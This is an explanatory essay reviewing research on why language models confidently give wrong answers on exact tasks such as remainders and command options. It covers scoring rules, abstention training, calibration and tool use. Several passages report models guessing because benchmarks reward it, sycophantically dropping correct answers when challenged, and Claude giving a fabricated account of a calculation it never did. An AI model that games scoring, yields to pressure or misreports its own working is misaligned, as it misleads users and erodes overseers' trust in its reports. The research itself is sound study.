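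A rarely mentioned command option is much like a birthday that appears only in an obituary, because a model has few chances to learn either. This fits the high error rates in KaliBench, where many of the tools are obscure. But the theorem assumes that each right answer is chosen at random from a list, whereas many option names follow conventions that a model can learn.

Option names may also have only a few plausible rivals, so the term |V|/|E| isn't always small. For questions with exactly one right answer among C candidates, and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without that term or δ:

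generation error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × the lowest classification error that this type of model can achieve.

If `--silent` and `--silence` are the only candidates, and no model of this type can tell which tools use which, the lowest classification error is 1/2, so the model must be wrong at least half the time. This statistical reason for error doesn't apply to grep's `-r`, which appears in many commands. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about the titles of published articles, which usually appear in several places.

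They also find "no statistical reason" for errors on facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. They note that such mistakes are often called reasoning or arithmetic errors and may not count as hallucinations.

A wrong remainder must therefore have another cause. This type of model may be unable to represent the rule well, or it may be able to but training has found a poor approximation. The parity experiments and the hand-written addition circuits suggest that the second problem is common. In a simpler example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled out the word and counted one. They attribute the error more to the model than to a lack of information, and note that the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K hide the individual letters.

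Some questions would also take too much computation to answer. Anyone can break the small RSA example from earlier by factoring 187, but a real key is hundreds of digits long. A rule still determines the decrypted message, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find it in a reasonable time without the secret key, so the best available answer is "I don't know."

### Tests that score a blank like an error

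Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring, including MATH (a set of competition problems) and SWE-bench (which tests software repairs).

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula.) If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

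q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3,

which is above zero only if q is above 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A leaves the other 30 blank, while Model B guesses and gets 6 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 3 |
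|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same, because a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison. They also want each question to include the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. One model could in principle score best at every stated threshold, but if the threshold is left out, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

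### Whether models respond to a penalty

Telling trained models that wrong answers will be penalized does little to make them abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of their answers wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points a question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

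This doesn't mean that models lack any usable signal of doubt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained more often as its confidence fell, with even odds at 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. (The researchers estimated confidence from the model's answer probabilities.)

Kalai and colleagues are counting on developers to train their models differently if the best-known tests penalise errors. Whether developers would do so is an open question, but researchers have tested whether a penalty works when it is part of training.

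*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on factual questions using GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to a question and favours those with above-average rewards. If every response is either wrong or "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain. The paper compared this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on the CRAG benchmark, with and without documents from a search system.

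| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | no | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | no | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | no | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| None of this kind | yes | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | yes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | yes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward turned nearly all the abstentions into answers, most of them wrong. This is good evidence for the second stage of the argument, though it comes from factual questions.

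Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, each with a different penalty for errors, on the harder problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset. The last two columns give the points each copy would earn on 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
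| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and only one right answer per hundred questions. The penalty of 10 removed about 26 right answers to avoid 9 errors, which makes sense only if errors do serious harm. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also found that moderately encouraging models to abstain reduced errors without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

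Training can make a model abstain too often. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain from everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained from 97% of the easier puzzles early in training but only 10% later. A model may not recover, because once every sampled response to a question is "I don't know", GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *KARL* (2026) reports this "abstention collapse" even with simple rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

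### One model for every threshold

A stated threshold is useful only if the same model guesses readily at 10% and abstains much more often at 90%. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with the penalty written in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by just 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to how GRPO scales rewards. The method subtracts the average reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four responses to a question are wrong and four abstain. At a threshold of 50%, an error carries a penalty of 1, so the wrong answers score 0.5 below the average and the abstentions 0.5 above it. At 90%,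 the penalty is 9 and the gap on each side is 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1 in both cases, so the training signal no longer reflects the size of the penalty.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down all rewards at high thresholds, more so as training went on, because a few very large penalties would otherwise have dominated. This scaling doesn't change when an answer is worth giving. Their 4-billion-weight model then abstained from about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

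The shortfall depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%, it was zero on two of the three mathematics benchmarks and 9 percentage points on the hardest. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it was 38 points, hardly better than the 39 points after ordinary right-or-wrong training. When the model had to answer all of those questions, it got only about 5% right. When the facts are simply missing, He and colleagues suggest, a confidence threshold has less to separate. They didn't test command-line options, but this is a discouraging sign for them, because a model also has to remember their names.

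Another approach rewards an accurate statement of confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. As *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) states the rule, known as RLCR, the reward is

y − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. On average, the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. A separate program can then discard answers below a chosen threshold.

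He and colleagues compared both methods in a 30-billion-weight model, pooling all the test questions. The average shortfall was 4.5 points after ordinary training, 2.5 with the confidence reward and 0.1 with their own method. Pooling makes all three shortfalls look smaller, because the many easier questions hide the failures on obscure facts.

### Questions that a model could work out

A user who asks for 1025 mod 57 wants 56, and "I don't know" would be a poor reply from a system that can do the division in writing. The scoring rule allows for this, because working out the answer can score higher than abstaining. Suppose an immediate answer has a 60% chance of being right and written working raises this to 99%. With a threshold of 75%, the immediate answer earns −0.6 points on average, abstaining earns 0, and working it out earns 0.96.

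An abstention can also be used to trigger another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to their most cautious model first, then to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained. They left the model trained without a penalty out of this sequence, which got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong. That model alone got about as many right but 11.4% wrong.

Another objection is that a system with tools need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues themselves describe one that never would: a database of questions and answers, with a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, that otherwise replies "I don't know". Their inequality limits the accuracy of text predictors fitted closely to their source, so it doesn't apply to this system. The scoring argument still applies to systems with tools, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing will score higher on most tests than admitting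 doubt. The results from TruthRL support this. Even with documents to consult, the model trained on a right-or-wrong reward almost never abstained, and it gave about twice as many wrong answers as the model trained with the three-way reward.

The word "guess" may also understate the problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, and that methods that look for disagreement between a model's responses can miss consistent errors. In the test of remainders modulo 57, GPT-4.1 usually gave its top answer a probability above 80%. If it had answered only when that probability was at least 75%, it would still have given most of those answers, including wrong ones.

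## Why a wrong answer sounds as sure as a right one

A user who asked GPT-4.1 for 1025 mod 57 would probably have seen either 59 or 58, and nothing in the reply would have shown that the model had given the two answers almost equal probability. "Confidence" can mean the probabilities inside the model, the certainty its words express, or how convinced a reader is afterwards. Researchers have measured all three, and the results often don't match.

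### The right digit inside a wrong answer

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for signs of a mistake just before the model writes it. Google's Gemma 2 2B got about 99% of three-digit additions right, making 3,329 mistakes on about 320,000 sums with totals below 1000. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong first digit, but only about 16% had the wrong last digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made similar errors. They reliably got the last digit right but sometimes misjudged the size of the answer.

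They put together 800 sums, about half of which Gemma had answered wrongly, and recorded its internal vector at the equals sign. They trained some probes to read the first digit Gemma was about to write, and others to read the first digit of the correct answer. In the last few of Gemma's 26 layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. The probes for the correct digit couldn't have done this by copying Gemma's answer, because that answer was wrong in about half of the sums.

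One of the successful probes treats the digits as points on a circle. It uses two learned lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, to turn the vector x into a point on a plane, and reads the digit from the point's angle:

digit = (10 / 2π) × atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x).

The function atan2 gives the angle, and each digit takes up a tenth of a full turn. This simple probe did about as well as much more elaborate ones, while a probe for digits arranged along a straight line failed.

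A probe might do the addition itself instead of reading a result that Gemma had computed. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, where the probes could read the digits of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding, they should have found the correct sum there too, but they found it only in much later layers. Even so, Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the later layers contain "partial, noisy information" about the result, which a probe can refine and Gemma sometimes fails to decode, rather than a clean copy of the right answer. This fits the evidence that models estimate carries imprecisely.

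Either way, the model's internal state contains information about whether its answer will be wrong. Detectors built from these probes predicted whether the first digit of Gemma's answer would be wrong, mostly with over 90% accuracy. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems when Gemma wrote each step as an equation. On steps written in ordinary prose, the best detector, trained on sums with a wider range of numbers, was 72% accurate.

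These figures come from test sets in which about half of the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma gets only about 1 in 100 three-digit sums wrong. If a detector flagged 90% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers, in 10,000 sums it would flag about 94 errors and 990 correct answers.

Finding an error was also much easier than fixing it. In the word problems, the detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The researchers added a remark that the step looked suspicious and had Gemma redo the sum. This corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. A remark that the step was definitely wrong corrected only 16 and made one right answer wrong. Gemma had to produce the new total immediately after the equals sign, so the same difficulty probably arose again.

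### Near-certainty after wrong working

Probes require access to a model's internal vectors, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Token probabilities are easier to obtain, but they can be misleading when the model writes out its working. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, had five open models solve word problems and compared the probability of the final answer with how often it was right. They measured the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

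ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|.

On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, Qwen3-8B got 81% of the answers right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19. This means it gave nearly all its final answers a probability close to 100%, including the 19% that were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B got only 35% right and had an ECE of 0.62.

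The final answer often repeats a number from the working. When GPT-4.1 wrote that 44² mod 187 is 65, any doubt would have shown in the probabilities at that point. Once 65 is in the text, the model can easily predict it again on the next line, so its high probability there is not evidence that 65 is correct.

Using the probabilities of all the tokens in the response therefore helps. On GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, this lowered Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05. No single token was enough to identify an error, but the average probability tended to rise during responses that ended correctly and fall during the others. On GSM-Hard, the same method lowered the ECE only to 0.46, so the model was still far too confident.

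Developers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards by comparing it with the model's results on questions whose answers they know. Ma and colleagues found that 50 such questions were often enough for a large improvement. But a correction fitted to Llama's results on GSM-Hard made the model's confidence less accurate on GSM8K, so developers need to know roughly how hard users' questions will be.

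### What the sentence leaves out

The text shows which token the software picked but not how probable that token was. The model could still add a warning, since later forward passes can use its internal vectors from earlier positions. But it has to learn to write one, and many of the texts it learns exact tasks from contain no such warnings. Manuals don't list an option as "probably `--silence`", and textbook solutions rarely give two possible remainders. Tests that reward guessing give developers little reason to change this.

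A model will usually state a level of confidence if asked, but that statement is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This may go too far, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models compute a confidence estimate while generating an answer and retrieve it when asked, and that the estimate contains information beyond the token probabilities. But it also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. A model can therefore contain useful information about its likely accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't properly reflect.

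### Asking for a percentage

Small models are poor at stating how sure they are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Fifty questions required precise calculation. One was to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest whole number. Since √867 is 29.4448…, the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. Rounding the root to 29.445 first gives a digit of 5 and a wrong answer of 107.

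All the models did well on the calculations and stated suitable levels of confidence, except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, which did poorly on both. The models were graded by Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The confidence reward RLCR uses the same penalty in training. Across all four kinds of question, five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 0.103, and Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

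A Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good score doesn't prove that a model's confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly and always gave 100% confidence would score 0.10, slightly better than the best models in the study. Users rarely ask a chatbot for a probability, so a model that can give accurate ones may still answer wrongly without any sign of doubt.

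Even accurate confidence percentages may not identify the wrong answers. If a model gets 75% of its answers right and always reports 75% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The AUC (or AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds typical values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In its example, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers.

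Post-training seems to affect calibration in more than one way. ConfidenceBench cites research that found training on human preferences distorted models' internal probabilities, and other research that found training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. But a 2023 study, cited in the paper on small models, found that the stated confidence of preference-trained models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though the models still overstate their confidence when simply asked for it. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones. None of these results isolates the effect of post-training on exact tasks.

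Researchers can also train models to state confidence more accurately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method for mathematics and programming that checks code by running tests. A model that divides its probability between "0.6" and "0.9" still writes only one of them, so its stated confidence loses information just as its answer does. The paper therefore also calculates confidence from the probabilities of the possible digits, which keeps that information.

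### A false account of the working

Readers may also judge an answer by its explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had combined a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing sums in a single pass.

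That mismatch is harmless when the answer is right, but it matters more in another of Anthropic's examples, where Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number and couldn't easily calculate it. Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the internal computation.

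Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so the model may have done a calculation that the method missed. The examples are still good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it got its answer.

### "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer can challenge it, but the response may be no more informative. In the transcript from York University, ChatGPT withdrew two defensible statements as readily as one real mistake. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, asking "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon 10% to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

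Those figures leave out the wrong answers that a challenge might correct, which Lee (2026) also counted in *Room to Reconsider*. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let them write a reply, and then recorded their final choice. The table shows the effect of limiting the length of that reply.

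| Model | Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
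| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

The longer limit raised the number of corrections much more than the number of abandoned answers. (The changes for OLMo-2, and for Qwen3-4B with short replies, are small enough to be chance.) If a is the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

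change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k.

A challenge therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. If the model started at 95% accuracy and the other rates stayed the same, a challenge would lower its accuracy by almost 11 points. But the other rates would probably change. On an easier set of questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and still gained from the challenge.

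Even among right answers to which Qwen3-4B had given a probability of at least 90%, it abandoned 11.3% in long replies. A concession also didn't reliably mean that a model would change its answer. OLMo-2 began 80% of its long replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. Similarly, ChatGPT apologized in Naik's conversations and then repeated the same mistake.

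*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result for questions with short factual answers. Challenges that contained no new information made models abandon right answers but did not correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference, because a model with room to write can redo a calculation, but thinking longer won't supply a fact it never learned. If so, "Are you sure?" is more likely to fix a wrong remainder than a wrong option name, although neither study tested this.

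A challenge can mislead a model more when it includes a wrong argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability exercises. Two ways of presenting a suggestion lowered performance by an average of 11% and 7%, while a wrong solution produced by another model lowered it by 34%. Some of the strongest models, including DeepSeek V3.2, were among the most vulnerable.

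Preference training could teach models to agree with users, since people may prefer responses that agree with them, but the evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites one study in which preference training neither added to nor removed agreement with users' opinions, and another in which OpenAI's models showed clear agreement only after instruction tuning. In a third study, models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and no post-training abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged.

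### What readers take from the prose

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. The researchers then showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers failed to recognise wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time, even though they could look things up and run code. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were wrong.

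Seven of the 12 participants blamed their mistakes on explanations that seemed logical and insightful, or on solutions that were thorough and easy to read. A comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers found that ChatGPT used more words associated with confidence and analysis than people did, and fewer that warned of risks. For example, it wrote things like "this will certainly fix it", whereas people wrote "I guess". Its code also looked right, since 98% of its examples were syntactically correct. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between missing an error and lacking expertise in the topic, but with 12 participants they could easily have failed to detect a link.

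*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence with the models' own. Its 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For readers of the ordinary explanations, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated how often the answers were right.

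In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Readers trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates of whether an answer was right were more accurate. So people can use expressions of doubt if the model provides them. But knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help these readers answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves.

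These models are old, but a more recent study used the kind of written reasoning current systems produce. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and showed them eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

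| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

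Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this only in part. In every group, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Showing them the full reasoning did not change that share, but it raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points. People shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

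Participants' impressions of the reasoning were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found the reasoning helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

Access to an AI system can also make people less willing to leave a question open. In the first experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions, while those who could ask an AI almost never did. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where all the AI's answers were wrong.

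### When nobody reports the result

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistants to trust. They used hard questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, the model had always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

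When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Jones and colleagues don't consider that difference meaningful. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The assistants argued for wrong answers because they were instructed to, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

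An invented command-line option usually produces an error message, but a wrong remainder doesn't. A user could therefore rely on many wrong remainders before having any reason to trust the chatbot less.

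## What written working, tools and checkers repair

The poster who asked GPT-4.1 for 1025 mod 57 had told it to write only the number. A model that is allowed to write out its working can use long division, which breaks the problem into steps that are each small enough for a single pass. For each digit of 1025, from left to right, the model multiplies the last remainder by 10, adds the digit, and subtracts as many 57s as will fit.

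| Digit | Ten times the last remainder, plus the digit | 57s that fit | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 102 | 1 | 45 |
| 5 | 455 | 7 | 56 |

The answer is 56, and the third column gives the quotient, 17. However long the number is, no step involves a number larger than 569, because the previous remainder is at most 56 and the next digit is at most 9.

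In the last step, 8 × 57 is 456, only 1 more than 455. A model that estimated the digit might choose 8, but it would then have to write a remainder of −1, which is obviously wrong. Other mistakes are harder to see. If the model wrote 57 × 7 as 409 instead of 399, it would get 46, which is a possible remainder. Multiplying back would expose the mistake, because 17 × 57 + 46 is 1015, not 1025.

### Why steps on the page add computation

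Each token of working adds a forward pass, but the extra passes matter less than what the model writes during them. Once the model has written "45", the next step needs only that number and the digit 5, so the model can ignore the digits it has already used. Writing the running parity likewise made it easy for small transformers to compute the parity of a row of bits, a very sensitive problem because flipping any bit changes the answer.

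According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers without a chain of thought (written intermediate steps) can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing the machine's state and memory into its text.

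Computing a remainder takes far less than that. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can recognise any regular language if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The numbers that leave a remainder of 56 when divided by 57 form a regular language, because the machine needs only 57 states, one for each possible remainder.

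These results concern what a transformer can compute, not what it learns in training. They also don't prove that GPT-4.1 had to fail, since TC⁰ circuits can do division.

In theory, a single pass cannot solve some other problems, such as working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained on problems of this type were always right when they wrote a chain of steps, regardless of input length. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. The paper's theory also predicts that meaningless filler tokens would not help, even though they add just as many passes. The chain has to contain intermediate results, but people need not be able to read them.

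### What reasoning models gain

Writing out steps clearly helps models multiply. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but even leading models can't do five-digit multiplications unless they can write steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models of that time added well with or without reasoning, but no model without it scored above 60% on multiplication, division or powers. The score was based on relative error, so a near miss could earn some credit. Reasoning models did better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

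Written steps don't stop errors from growing with length. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well models count items in long texts, with and without thinking first. Thinking raised the average accuracy in every group of tests. The errors also followed a different pattern. Without thinking, the models behaved roughly as if they had a noisy estimate of the count and rounded it to the nearest whole number, much like the noisy carries in long addition. With thinking, a formula for a series of separate steps fitted better:

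P(correct) = (1 − α) × (1 − γ)ᴺ.

Here N is the number of steps, γ is the chance of a mistake at each step, and α is the chance of failing for an unrelated reason. If γ is 0.1% and α is zero, a model counts 100 items correctly 90% of the time but 1,000 items only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes never cancel or get corrected. On counts that weren't used to fit it, its predictions of accuracy had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The typical error was 15.2 points for the rounding account of models that didn't think first.

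Models can also fail on very short problems. When Sato tested GPT-5.2 through the ordinary web interface in January 2026, it often misclassified the string of 11 brackets as balanced, even with thinking enabled. Sato tried many variations but gives no error rate, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

A few written steps should be enough to check whether a string of brackets is balanced. The model could add 1 for every opening bracket and subtract 1 for every closing one, and the string would be balanced only if the count never fell below zero and ended at zero. But the model must first copy the brackets correctly, because written working can't repair a question it has misread. Software may pack several brackets into one token, which hides how many there are, though nobody has shown that this caused the error.

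### Models that check their own work

A reasoning model often goes back over its steps before answering. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often models trained to think at length and ordinary instruction-tuned models recovered from errors in their reasoning on six tests. The thinking models recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often on three of the tests and about as often on two others. On the sixth, a logic test called LogiQA2, they recovered from 11% of errors, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary models.

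Every model group recovered from fewer than half of its errors on every test, and groups that recovered more often didn't always get more answers right. On one test, the thinking models recovered from 16.8% of their errors and the ordinary models from 6.3%, but both answered about 51% of the questions correctly.

Longer checking may also not improve the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), the longest responses from two Alibaba models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, contained a lot of verification and rephrasing that neither advanced the solution nor introduced errors. For DeepSeek-R1, an unusually long response was a sign that the model was struggling and would probably get the problem wrong.

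Neither study tested remainders or commands, so they provide only weak evidence about exact tasks. Their results agree with the earlier experiments, in which Gemma rarely fixed a sum flagged as suspicious, while small Qwen models corrected many of their wrong answers when they had room to write.

Recalculating an answer a different way is probably a better check than rereading the working. A model that has written "57 × 7 = 409" while multiplying 57 by 17 may repeat the error when it rereads the line, but multiplying 17 by 57 is a different calculation and could give a different result. A model has no second way to work out an option name, which is probably why documentation in the prompt raised scores on obscure commands much more than reasoning did.

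### Handing the calculation to a program

A model that can run Python only has to write `1025 % 57`. The interpreter returns 56, and would be just as reliable if 1025 were a hundred-digit number. But in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave wrong answers when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

Sato suggests that a model might skip a tool when a sum looks easy enough to do directly, or skip some calls when a long problem requires many. Sato also cites research showing that a model's next-token predictions become much less certain just after a tool returns a result, perhaps because such results are unlike most of its training text.

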